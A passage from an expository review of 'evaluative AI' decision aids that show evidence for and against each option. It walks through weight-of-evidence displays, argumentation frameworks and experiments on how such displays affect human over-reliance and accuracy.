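| Read about the bias | 3.97 | 5.83 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| Unrelated questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.55 | 5.27 | 5.25 |

Writing counter-arguments removed about two-fifths of the belief that had survived the retraction, and reading them removed all of it. Measured against the unrelated questionnaire, reading had about three times the effect of writing (1.36 standard deviations against 0.43). The effect of writing was barely statistically significant, and the researchers checked effect sizes while collecting data, which makes borderline results less trustworthy. But this checking can't explain a difference as large as the one between reading and writing.

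Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people were unwilling to put in the effort to write arguments, or couldn't think of good ones, but they measured neither. The people who read arguments also got three written by the researchers, while the writers got only one, so the comparison is partly between better and worse arguments. That difference may be why supplying counter-arguments is useful in practice, since the person who supplies them usually knows more than the reader. For example, a patient who has never heard of an ESR might only be able to write a general objection such as "the doctor might be wrong".

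But supplied arguments can also push people too far. The readers in this experiment finished slightly below where they started, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The three arguments against the fake study happened to balance what people had just read. Someone with no opinion who read the same three arguments would get a one-sided explanation for the opposite view, and would have to trust whoever chose them.

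Few people have strong feelings about what makes a good firefighter, so the participants had little reason to resist the arguments they were given. People with opinions to defend, like Edwards and Smith's students, might have tried to refute them. An argument you wrote yourself is harder to dismiss as the work of someone on the other side, although Koriat's volunteers still ignored theirs.

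## How an explanation for and against is built

Software can supply the other side of a case every time, so readers don't have to think of it themselves. Miller proposed in 2023 that decision aids should do this, and called the approach evaluative AI. The program gives evidence for and against each option and does not necessarily recommend one. Miller contrasts Bluster, a friend who gives you an answer and then defends it, with Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which they preferred, over 100 people chose Prudence and three chose Bluster, though the names may have influenced their choice.

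One of Miller's two objections to recommendations is that they take control away from the person making the decision. If a program gives only its reasons for diagnosing arteritis, a doctor considering another diagnosis can't see the case for that diagnosis.

The other objection is that recommendations don't match how people form and test hypotheses. Miller draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce, who described people noticing something surprising, thinking of possible causes, judging how plausible each one is and settling on one for the time being. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found that experts narrow the options to a few by intuition, then look for evidence on them one at a time. A recommendation interrupts this process, because the doctor who was trying to explain an aching jaw now also has to work out why the program returned "arteritis".

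A tool that fits the way people think may not help them if their thinking is biased. Miller's most useful evidence on this is J. W. Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A tool could therefore leave the first guess to people's intuition and help them look for evidence against it, which they tend not to do.

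Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against. Miller recommends this approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely enough to leave time for it, and admits that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations.

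### From probabilities to bars

Le and colleagues turned the proposal into software that helps people judge whether a house's price is low, medium or high. They used records of 1,920 houses in Ames, Iowa, divided equally among the three price ranges. The user picks a price range from a drop-down list. For each of six features, such as the house's age and location, the program estimates how probable that feature is in the chosen range and in the other two. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is the feature's weight of evidence. The program shows positive weights as blue bars and negative ones as red, with marks along the axis to show which are large enough to matter.

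The example is a recently built house in a poor location with a good kitchen. The invented figures below give the percentage of houses in each price range that have each of these features.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently built | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Poor location | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Good kitchen | 20% | 40% | 80% |

Suppose the user selects "high". Of the high-priced houses, 90% are recently built, compared with an average of 30% in the other two ranges, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and the weight is +4.8 decibans. The same calculation for every feature and price range gives the lengths of the bars.

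| Weight (decibans) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently built | −8.5 | 0 | +4.8 |
| Poor location | +4.8 | 0 | −8.5 |
| Good kitchen | −4.8 | −1.0 | +4.3 |
| **Total** | **−8.5** | **−1.0** | **+0.6** |

Le and colleagues' formula adds up the weights for each price range and, when the ranges are equally common, picks the one with the highest total. Here it wrongly picks "high". If the features are independent within each price range, multiplying the percentages in each column of the first table shows that 1.8% of low-priced houses, 10% of medium-priced ones and 7.2% of high-priced ones have all three features. A house with all three therefore has a 53% probability of being medium-priced and a 38% probability of being high-priced.

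The bars are misleading because they group low-priced and high-priced houses together as "not medium". Half of those houses are recently built and half are in poor locations, the same as for medium-priced houses, so neither feature seems to matter. But because the cheap ones are mostly old and the expensive ones are mostly in good locations, only 9% have both features, compared with 25% of medium-priced houses. The combination is therefore good evidence for a medium price, but no single bar shows this.

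This can happen only with more than two hypotheses. If the user compares medium directly with high, the three weights are −2.6, +7.0 and −3.0, and their total of +1.4 correctly favours medium. Miller wants decision aids to explain the trade-offs between any two options, and this is a good reason to do so.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the method Le and colleagues used. Its general formula, like Good's, avoids the error by weighing each feature given the ones already counted. For a medium price, recent construction still has a weight of 0, but a poor location now has a weight of +4.4, because very few recently built houses outside the medium price range are in poor locations. The total becomes +3.5, which gives the correct 53%. However, if the program counts location first, location gets 0 and recent construction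 gets +4.4. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter, and they also let designers group features, so a single bar could represent "recently built in a poor location".

### When features overlap

Le and colleagues' program treats features as independent within each price range, a shortcut called naive Bayes, because it is much easier to estimate each feature separately than to estimate how they all vary together.

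Suppose the display also includes construction quality, and the houses with good construction are exactly the ones with good kitchens. The two features will have the same bar under every price range. Each bar is correct on its own, but the reader sees two reasons where there is only one. If the program counts both, its probability for a high price rises from 38% to 57%, although the second feature adds no information about the house. Weighing construction quality given the kitchen would correctly reduce its bar to zero, but a reader might then conclude that construction quality is unrelated to price. Showing one bar for both features would be clearer.

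Le and colleagues also suggest that users should be able to adjust each weight according to how important they think its feature is. For example, a doctor examining a photograph of a skin lesion should ignore dense hair even if the program has given it a large weight. Such adjustments make sense when the program has learned a coincidence. But the reader of the five findings reached 0.86 by the same arithmetic, giving D and E half their proper weight. The display can't show whether a user is correcting the program or discounting unwelcome evidence.

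Even specialists can misread weight-of-evidence displays. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning practitioners as they used a tool of this kind. Seven struggled with prior probabilities during the tutorial, although the tool displayed the prior odds separately from the evidence. Some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

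### Sorting scores and writing arguments

A for-and-against explanation can also start from SHAP values, which already have plus and minus signs. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, used a simple statistical model to estimate whether people in Germany earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and smoking. Characteristics that raised the estimate went in one column and those that lowered it went in another. Each column had a bar chart and a text that GPT-4o wrote from the numbers. Because there were only two possible answers, every reason for one was a reason against the other, so a single set of SHAP values was enough to fill both columns.

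SHAP can split the credit between overlapping features, as it did with the balcony and the terrace, so a display that leaves out small scores could omit a strong objection entirely.

In *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues sort features into reasons for, reasons against and neutral features. They do this separately with SHAP, LIME and a third explanation tool, and a language model reports the results in conversation. In their trial with flower species, a feature counts as a reason if its score is above 0.10 or below -0.10, so scores of 0.11 and 0.90 are both labelled "pro".

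The program also reports how far the three tools agree. This may reassure users more than it should, because all three explain the same model and can agree perfectly when it is wrong. The formula also overstates agreement. If two tools classify a feature as a reason against and the third as a reason for, the formula gives 48% agreement. Under the paper's own rules, an even split between "for" and "against" should score zero, and a version of the formula that followed those rules would give about 8%.

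In both systems, the language model only puts existing scores into words, so someone can check its text against the numbers. Ermellino and colleagues tested 50 inputs on several language models and found no invented content. A language model can also write the case for and against each option without any scores. This works for questions that nobody has built a statistical model for, but it makes invented facts harder to catch. The language model can also write an equally fluent paragraph for each side, no matter how unequal the evidence is.

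The reasons may also have nothing to do with how the model reached its estimate. Suppose it lists jaw pain as a reason to suspect arteritis. If someone deletes the jaw pain from the patient's record and the estimate stays the same, the estimate probably didn't depend on jaw pain. Jaw pain is still a good reason to suspect arteritis, so listing it can help a doctor form their own opinion, but it would mislead a doctor who is deciding whether to trust the model's estimate.

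### Arguments that attack and support each other

In August 2026, Yin, Miller and colleagues published *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, a position paper that reports no experiment. It proposes organising this material with computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network of arguments. Each hypothesis and each piece of evidence is an argument with an initial weight between 0 and 1. Weighted arrows show which arguments support or attack which others. A formula calculates each argument's final strength from its initial weight and the strengths of its supporters and attackers, and a program ranks the hypotheses by final strength.

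Their example has symptoms such as a high fever and a cough at the bottom, diagnoses such as viral pneumonia and asthma in the middle, and treatments at the top. A diagnosis is both a hypothesis that the symptoms support or attack and evidence for or against a treatment. With every initial weight at 0.5 and every arrow at full weight, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. Le and colleagues' bars connect each feature directly to each option, so they can't represent the middle step.

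One piece of evidence can also weaken another. In the arteritis case, the low ESR counts against the diagnosis, but it counts less if the patient has already been taking steroids, which can lower the ESR.

One of the formulas that Yin and colleagues consider suitable, called quadratic energy, adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers, with each strength multiplied by the weight of its arrow. If the result *E* is positive, an argument with initial weight *w* has a final strength of

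*w* + (1 − *w*) × *E*² / (1 + *E*²)

If we treat each of the five findings A to E as certain and set each arrow's weight to a tenth of the finding's decibans, the support is 1.38 and the attack is 1.18, so their difference, *E*, is 0.20. If the disease starts with a strength of 0.5, it ends at 0.52, while its actual probability is 0.62. These strengths can rank hypotheses, but readers shouldn't treat them as probabilities.

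Yin and colleagues list seven principles that a ranking of hypotheses should satisfy. For example, extra evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and adding supporting and opposing evidence that cancel each other out should leave the ranking unchanged. They report that several widely used formulas satisfy the four principles about how evidence affects rank, but that nobody knows whether small changes in the evidence could reverse a ranking.

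None of the seven principles prevents the same argument from being counted more than once, so a language model can strengthen a hypothesis each time it restates one supporting argument in new words. If argument B only repeats argument A, B should not count. The designer can add an arrow from A attacking B, but with quadratic energy, even an arrow of full weight only cuts B's strength from 1 to 0.5.

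The proposal lets users challenge any part of the network, by changing a weight or adding an argument, and see how the ranking changes. Existing methods can also calculate which weights to change to give a hypothesis a desired strength. This is a good way to find out what a conclusion depends on, but it also gives someone with a favourite hypothesis a list of the evidence to discount. Yin and colleagues recognise that users may add misleading evidence, and suggest restricting who can contribute and giving more weight to trusted sources. Those measures wouldn't stop a trusted doctor from sincerely judging unwelcome findings too harshly, although a colleague could see which weights the doctor had changed.

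The proposal also assumes that someone has already built the network correctly, which Yin and colleagues call a core bottleneck. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Toni and colleagues, 2026) explains that computational argumentation has traditionally relied on specialised information about each subject, while language models can work from ordinary text but their reasoning is hard to inspect. If a language model builds the network, users can follow every step from the arguments to the ranking but can't tell where the arguments and weights came from.

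### What the experiments vary

One difference between displays of evidence for and against that might change an experiment's result is whether they include a recommendation. Le and colleagues hid the program's own answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people require less evidence before deciding when they see a recommendation, which is a reason to hide it. Yin and colleagues' ranking is a borderline case. They describe it as the system's preferences rather than a final decision, but Miller warned in 2023 that even showing probabilities might make people fixate on the most likely option.

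Evidence can appear at once or on request. Miller's argument about control is a reason to let people ask for it, but then they might open only the side they like. Kornowicz compared five groups: one without help, one with only a recommendation, one with only evidence, one with both, and one that could open the evidence for and against with separate buttons. Comparing the evidence-only group with the group that got both isolates the effect of the recommendation, and comparing it with the button group isolates the effect of having to ask. Le and colleagues' drop-down list combines the two designs, because it shows both sides at once but only for the selected price range. Kornowicz points out that the list showed the evidence about a low price by default, which might have influenced people's answers.

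Some displays show how strong each finding is, while others only list the findings for and against. A list of the five findings would show three for and two against. If E's likelihood ratio were 1/50 instead of 1/5, the list would look the same, but the probability of disease would be 0.14 instead of 0.62.

Designers also have to decide how much space to give each side. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that helps people work out where a vehicle is going. For each possible destination, it shows the observation that most supports it and the one that most counts against it, and leaves a side empty if no observation fits. In the paper's example, a car turns towards a supermarket and a gas station, then drives past the gas station. The gas station gets one observation on each side, the supermarket gets only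 a supporting one, and a park in the other direction gets only an opposing one.

The program doesn't always choose the most informative observation, because it picks the supporting observation at which the running total of evidence is highest. For the supermarket, it picks the sixth observation, although the fifth raised the total about twice as much. A bar chart of all the observations would make this choice unnecessary and give each one space in proportion to its weight, whereas text tends to give strong and weak findings a sentence each.

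## Experiments comparing pro-and-con evidence with a justified recommendation

When a program gives evidence on every option instead of a justified recommendation, people usually no longer see its answer, see more of the evidence against that answer, and see the case for the other options. If they then make better decisions, any of these changes could be the reason. Four experiments published between 2024 and 2026 compared the two approaches, and each isolates something different.

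In the house-price experiment, Le and colleagues tested the effect of hiding the program's answer separately from the effect of adding evidence about the other price ranges. Each of 302 people judged 12 houses, dividing 100 points among low, medium and high prices according to how likely they thought each was. About a third of the participants saw the program's answer along with bars showing the evidence. Another third saw the same bars without the answer, so they didn't know which price range the bars were about. The rest could look up the bars for all three price ranges, also without seeing the answer. The researchers picked the houses so that the program was wrong about half of them.

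| | Answer and its evidence | Same evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on all three ranges, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong answers (over-reliance) | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Rejected right answers (under-reliance) | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Agreed with right answers | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Hiding the answer made people agree with the program less often, whether it was right or wrong. They agreed with 54% of its wrong answers and 59% of its right ones, so the unlabelled bars barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People who had the evidence on all three price ranges agreed with the same share of wrong answers but with 17 percentage points more of the right ones. The two designs would look equally good on over-reliance alone.

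Labelling alone may explain this improvement, rather than the evidence about rival price ranges. People who saw all three sets of bars also knew which price range each set belonged to, which may have made the bars usable. In a follow-up, Le and colleagues asked 95 new people to explain their choices in writing. Those who saw unlabelled bars mostly ignored them and reasoned from the house's features. For 10 of the 12 houses, those who saw evidence on every price range cited the bars more than either other group did.

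Some participants also noticed when the evidence for two price ranges was about equally strong, and one wrote that "both medium or low could be viable". A bare answer of "medium" doesn't show whether the program gives it a 95% or a 40% probability. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning how close the decision is, which a program could report without listing any evidence.

The improvement in the Brier score was modest. A well-calibrated person would average no more than 0.25, the score for always being 50% sure. All three groups did worse than that, so even the best was badly calibrated. The researchers had deliberately included many houses that the program got wrong, which made the task harder than usual. Each group took roughly 18 minutes.

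This experiment compares evidence for and against one recommended option with evidence for and against every option. The people who saw a recommendation also saw the features that counted against it, as red bars, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an explainer leaves out the opposing evidence.

### Evidence that people have to ask for

Kornowicz got a less encouraging result from 375 people in Germany. They each read profiles of four strangers and estimated the probability that each one earned more than the median income. Participants could receive a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The table shows the average Brier score and average time per stranger for each of the five groups.

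| Help from the program | People | Brier score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). Each person made only four estimates, so the scores are noisy and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Still, the group given only a recommendation had the best average score and was one of the two fastest, which gives some reason to doubt that showing evidence for and against is a large improvement on a recommendation.

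The recommendation in this experiment was a probability, such as 70%, which sums up the evidence on both sides, much as "1.6 to 1" sums up the five findings in the earlier example. Anyone who copied it every time would have averaged about 0.178. People who saw only the evidence had to combine up to 20 characteristics in their heads. In the house-price experiment, the recommendation only named a price range, so the evidence could add more.

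Of the 91 people who had to press a button to see each side, 57 (62.6%) opened both sides for all four strangers. The other 34 were spread fairly evenly between opening nothing and opening nearly everything. People usually opened the two sides within seconds of each other, so there is little sign that many read only the side they liked.

Unread evidence can't fully explain this group's poor score. Someone who never opens the evidence is in the same position as someone with no help, and the group with no help averaged 0.200. If the people who looked had done as well as those who received the evidence automatically, the whole group should have scored about 0.19. Its actual score of 0.230 is worse than both figures, though the difference may just be chance.

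Kornowicz also asked people how they had made their decisions. Those without help mentioned an average of 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics, compared with 1.6 among those who could request evidence. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI support may have left some of the thinking to the program. If so, hiding the recommendation doesn't guarantee that people will reason for themselves.

### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

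Two groups can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, therefore measures sensitivity and the criterion separately. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes cases where the right answer is yes from cases where it is no. The criterion is how much evidence they need before they say yes.

Suppose two doctors each see 100 patients who have arteritis and 100 who don't.

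| | Diagnoses it in patients who have it | Diagnoses it in patients who don't | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor | 69 | 7 | 162 of 200 |
| Hasty doctor | 93 | 31 | 162 of 200 |

The cautious doctor misses 31 patients with the disease and wrongly diagnoses 7 without it, while the hasty doctor misses 7 and wrongly diagnoses 31. They are equally accurate, but a patient would have good reason to care which doctor they saw.

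If *H* is the proportion of yes cases that someone correctly calls yes, and *F* is the proportion of no cases that they wrongly call yes, the two measures are

sensitivity: *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 93% becomes about 1.5. Both doctors have a sensitivity of about 2. The criterion is zero when a doctor favours neither answer, and it is about +0.5 for the cautious doctor and about −0.5 for the hasty one.

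Michaela Benk and Tim Miller applied these measures in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each. Each person did ten rounds with feedback and then ten without. The AI's answers came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time. One group had no AI, and another could explore the evidence and its uncertainty without seeing a recommendation. The other three groups saw a recommendation, either on its own, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations.

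Neither Brier scores nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But the criterion was lower in all three groups that saw a recommendation, by 0.19 when the recommendation came alone, 0.34 when it came with an explanation and 0.21 when people could also explore alternatives. So letting people explore alternatives didn't cancel the effect of the recommendation. A drop of 0.34 would take the cautious doctor from 69 correct diagnoses and 7 false ones to about 80 correct and 13 false.

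For people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, the criterion was 0.09 lower than without AI, which could be chance. This doesn't establish that hiding the recommendation made the difference, because the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 could also be chance, although the gap between 0.09 and 0.34 probably isn't. These people also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

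Benk and Miller call the lower criterion a "hidden bias". In their example of a forensic analyst looking for a suspect, needing less evidence to declare a match would mean accusing more innocent people. But people without AI were very cautious in this experiment, with an estimated criterion of 1.16. The recommendations moved the criterion closer to zero, which would be an improvement if themes were present half the time and both kinds of mistake were equally bad.

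A lower criterion also doesn't prove that people judged the words less carefully. A recommendation that is right 70% of the time is evidence too. If the AI answered yes more often than these cautious participants would have, anyone who sometimes followed it would say yes more often, even if they judged the words exactly as before.

The paper also reports that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion, and concludes that experts are just as susceptible to the shift. But this finding concerns where knowledgeable people set their criterion overall. Testing whether a recommendation moves them less than it moves other people requires comparing the size of the shift in each group. In addition, all of the participants were laypeople.

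### When the recommendation is wrong

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of presenting evidence for and against. European law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and users have to give reasons. In the experiment, 450 people in Germany looked through 12 social media posts, two of them illegal, and had to report the illegal ones under the right provision of German criminal law.

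A third of the participants had no AI support. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. Each participant with AI support got correct help on one illegal post and incorrect help on the other.

| Chose the right provision | Justified suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
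| When the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| When the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |

An error from the AI lowered accuracy by about 41 percentage points among people given a justified suggestion, but by only 8 among people given arguments on both sides. When the AI was right, the justified suggestion may have been slightly better. Accuracy was 4.7 points higher with it, which could be due to chance, but the researchers also couldn't rule out a true difference of more than five points.

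The benefit of seeing arguments on both sides depended on the kind of error the AI made. Suppose a post calls on people to burn down an office tomorrow, which is public incitement to crime. The AI might wrongly suggest a similar offence, such as breach of the peace, a broader one, such as incitement to hatred, or an irrelevant one, such as defamation. Sekwenz and colleagues report an advantage for arguments on both sides with every kind of error, but their estimates imply that these arguments multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 11 for similar offences and 4 for broader ones, and made no clear difference for irrelevant ones. People could usually see that an irrelevant suggestion was wrong without the arguments.

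People took longer when they had extra arguments to read. When the AI was right, the median time was about 236 seconds with arguments for and against and 204 seconds with a justified suggestion, though this difference was only just statistically significant.

Participants also had to explain in writing why the post was illegal. Two trained raters scored these explanations on how many of the legally required elements they covered, how proportionate and deep the reasoning was, and their overall quality. The scores were about the same in all three groups. So people who read arguments for and against can choose better answers without justifying them any better. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that there may have been less room for improvement because the reporting form already prompted everyone for legal elements and evidence.

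Choosing a better provision didn't lead people to choose milder penalties either. When the AI suggested too broad an offence, 92% of people who saw arguments on both sides chose a severe action, such as removing the post, compared with 82% of those who saw a justified suggestion. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that seeing both sides makes people more moderate in general.

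### Why the results differ

The four experiments differed in how often the program was wrong and in how people got the evidence.

| Experiment | Cases where the program was wrong | Source of the errors | How people got both sides | Effect compared with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Half | The program's own mistakes, chosen by the researchers | Shown for whichever price range they selected | Followed fewer wrong answers, rejected slightly more right ones |
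| Kornowicz | A quarter | The program's own mistakes | Shown at once or on request | No clear difference in accuracy |
| *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* | 30% | GPT-4's mistakes | Explored by the user | Similar accuracy, slower decisions |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Half | Planted by the researchers | Open to inspection for each provision | Much more accurate when the AI was wrong |

The program was wrong half the time in the two experiments with the clearest benefits. Such a high error rate is useful for studying mistakes, but it exaggerates the overall benefit of any design that makes people follow the program less. In ordinary use, the program will probably be right much more often, so people who follow it less will reject more good advice.

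How the errors arose also matters. In the house-price experiment, the evidence came from the same model that made the mistake, so the bars often supported the wrong price range too. People could not look up the true price, and they agreed with 53% of the wrong answers. In the legal experiment, the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments and played down the competing provisions. But people could reread the post and check whether it threatened a crime or displayed a banned symbol, which makes an argument for the wrong provision easier to reject.

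The planted errors may also have been easier to avoid for people who saw arguments on both sides. People given a suggestion saw a single highlighted provision and a reason to choose it. Those given arguments on both sides got a weaker push towards the same mistake, because the right provision still had arguments of its own. Many of the remaining provisions had only minimal or placeholder arguments, which could have helped readers narrow the list to a few serious candidates. The 28-point advantage therefore doesn't measure the effect of opposing arguments alone, although this is arguably how such a display would work in practice.

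Of the four, the legal experiment is also the only one that clearly compares one-sided explanations with explanations that argue for and against. Everyone who received evidence from Kornowicz's program got both sides, and Le's recommendations came with both red and blue bars. Sekwenz and colleagues made three changes at once by removing the highlighted answer, adding arguments against it, and adding arguments about the other answers. No group saw a highlighted suggestion with arguments against it. Testing that combination would show whether people can keep most of the 86.7% accuracy when the AI is right without falling to 46.0% when it is wrong.

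Adding a recommendation to two-sided evidence may make little difference. In Kornowicz's experiment, the scores were 0.201 with a recommendation and 0.185 without one. But participants estimated probabilities with a program that was usually right, so we can't tell from the averages whether they followed it when it was wrong.

### Doctors and pilots

Miller intended evaluative AI for consequential decisions by experts, but nearly everyone in these four experiments was a layperson recruited online. Experts might benefit more from the evidence because they can interpret it, or less because they already know it. Trials with professionals have mostly tested related designs, and their results are less favourable to hiding the recommendation.

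*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. 228 American critical care physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The AI gave each physician a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid.

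| Advice | Chose a treatment with the top rating | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a recommended treatment did significantly better than those shown options to avoid, but no form of advice was significantly better or worse than none. Surprisingly, the recommendations themselves were poor. Physicians often chose a treatment similar to the recommended one, for example by accepting the suggested fluids and changing the drugs. When the recommendation was bad, these similar treatments were far more likely to be good than less similar ones.

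Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the patient, while lists of options distracted them from the case. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". This counts against the idea that people decide better just because a program leaves them more freedom. It is weaker evidence about for-and-against explanations, because the lists gave physicians more options but no reasons for or against them.

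*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial in which 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other trauma specialists watched simulated cases of injured children. They had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no display, in some a display summarised the child's condition and flagged abnormal signs, and in others it also gave a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

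The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no display. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a clear effect. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that adding the recommendation helped.

Another reason for doubt is that accuracy differed even among answers settled before any recommendation appeared. Many participants settled on an answer at that stage, when both displays showed only the summary. These early answers were correct 64% of the time in cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% of the time in the others. Part of this gap could arise because the early answers exclude people who changed their minds after a recommendation, and chance probably explains some of it too.

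No display can show evidence that the system lacks, and *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested such a case. In the study, 32 professional pilots chose where to land after their destination closed. Hanover looked good, but it was filling up with diverted traffic, which the system had no data on. When there was no AI, one pilot in eight chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six in eight when the AI gave recommendations. The figure was four in eight with hints that flagged problems at each airport but no recommendation, and three in eight with both hints and recommendations.

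Groups of eight are too small to rank the three AI designs, but the hints didn't clearly protect pilots from overlooking something the system had left out. A table can list pros and cons for every airport and still omit the pro or con that matters, and its thoroughness may make the omission harder to notice. The hints also changed how pilots weighed what they saw. The system marked a slightly wet runway in Berlin in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. Designers could easily make a trivial objection look serious in the same way in a for-and-against display.

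*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 83% of questions correctly with a language model's help, compared with 71% without it. When they disagreed with the model, their response depended heavily on whether its answer came with one-sided support, in the form of a source that backed it. They adopted 77% of its correct answers when these came with such a source and 34% when they didn't. They resisted 35% of its incorrect answers when these came with a supporting source, compared with 92% when they didn't.

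A real source can support a wrong answer, for example if it describes a different kind of patient, and a search for support may miss the sources that disagree. But the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and someone already inclined to accept the answer might have read the source more generously. Biased reading and persuasion by a selective explanation fit these figures equally well, so the figures don't prove that the citations caused the difference.

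### Measuring confirmation bias

None of the four main experiments directly measured what people believed before they saw the program's evidence. The results can show whether people follow a program's mistakes, but they can't directly show whether people favour their own opinions. In the legal experiment, for example, the researchers chose which wrong provision the AI would support. A participant who chose that provision might have trusted the AI too much, or might have already thought it was correct and welcomed the support.

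Making fewer errors also doesn't mean people read the evidence more fairly. In Le's experiment, over-reliance would fall if people with evidence on all three price ranges read every bar fairly, but it would also fall if they discounted the bars against their favourite and still changed their minds when those bars were long enough.

The buttons in Kornowicz's experiment come closest to measuring one part of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out supporting evidence. Most people opened both sides, which suggests that one-sided searching wasn't the main problem. But opening the evidence against an opinion takes one click and doesn't show that someone weighed it fairly. Edwards and Smith's students read every argument against their views and then tried to refute them.

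The trauma trial did record early opinions. About half of participants' first answers came after they had heard the initial report and vital signs but before they heard the physical examination findings. Participants changed their answers in only 11% of decisions. They may have been reluctant to give up a first impression, but those whose first answer was right had no reason to change it.

A direct test would record people's opinions first and then vary the evidence at random. Suppose everyone has seen findings A, B and C and estimates the probability of disease at 0.96, though some leaned towards the disease from the start and others leaned against it. The researchers then show finding D, which has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, to a random half of each group. Anyone who gives D its full weight should drop to 0.89, while anyone who gives it half its weight should drop only to 0.93. If only the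 people who had favoured the disease stopped at 0.93, the researchers would have found a bias that the display didn't remove. They could then repeat the test with other displays to see whether both groups reach 0.89 with any of them.

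## Opposing arguments and debates about factual claims

Several experiments on factual claims recorded people's opinions first, unlike the main experiments on practical decisions. Factual claims are also simpler to argue about, because each is either true or false.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used claims that people had written from Wikipedia articles to try to fool others. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and only one spacecraft has visited it. Eighty participants, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, the third saw an explanation from ChatGPT that included its answer, and the fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one that the claim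 was true and one that it was false.

The table shows how often people in each group were right, separately for claims that ChatGPT's single explanation got right and claims it got wrong. Groups that never saw that explanation are split the same way.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's explanation was right | ChatGPT's explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
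| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

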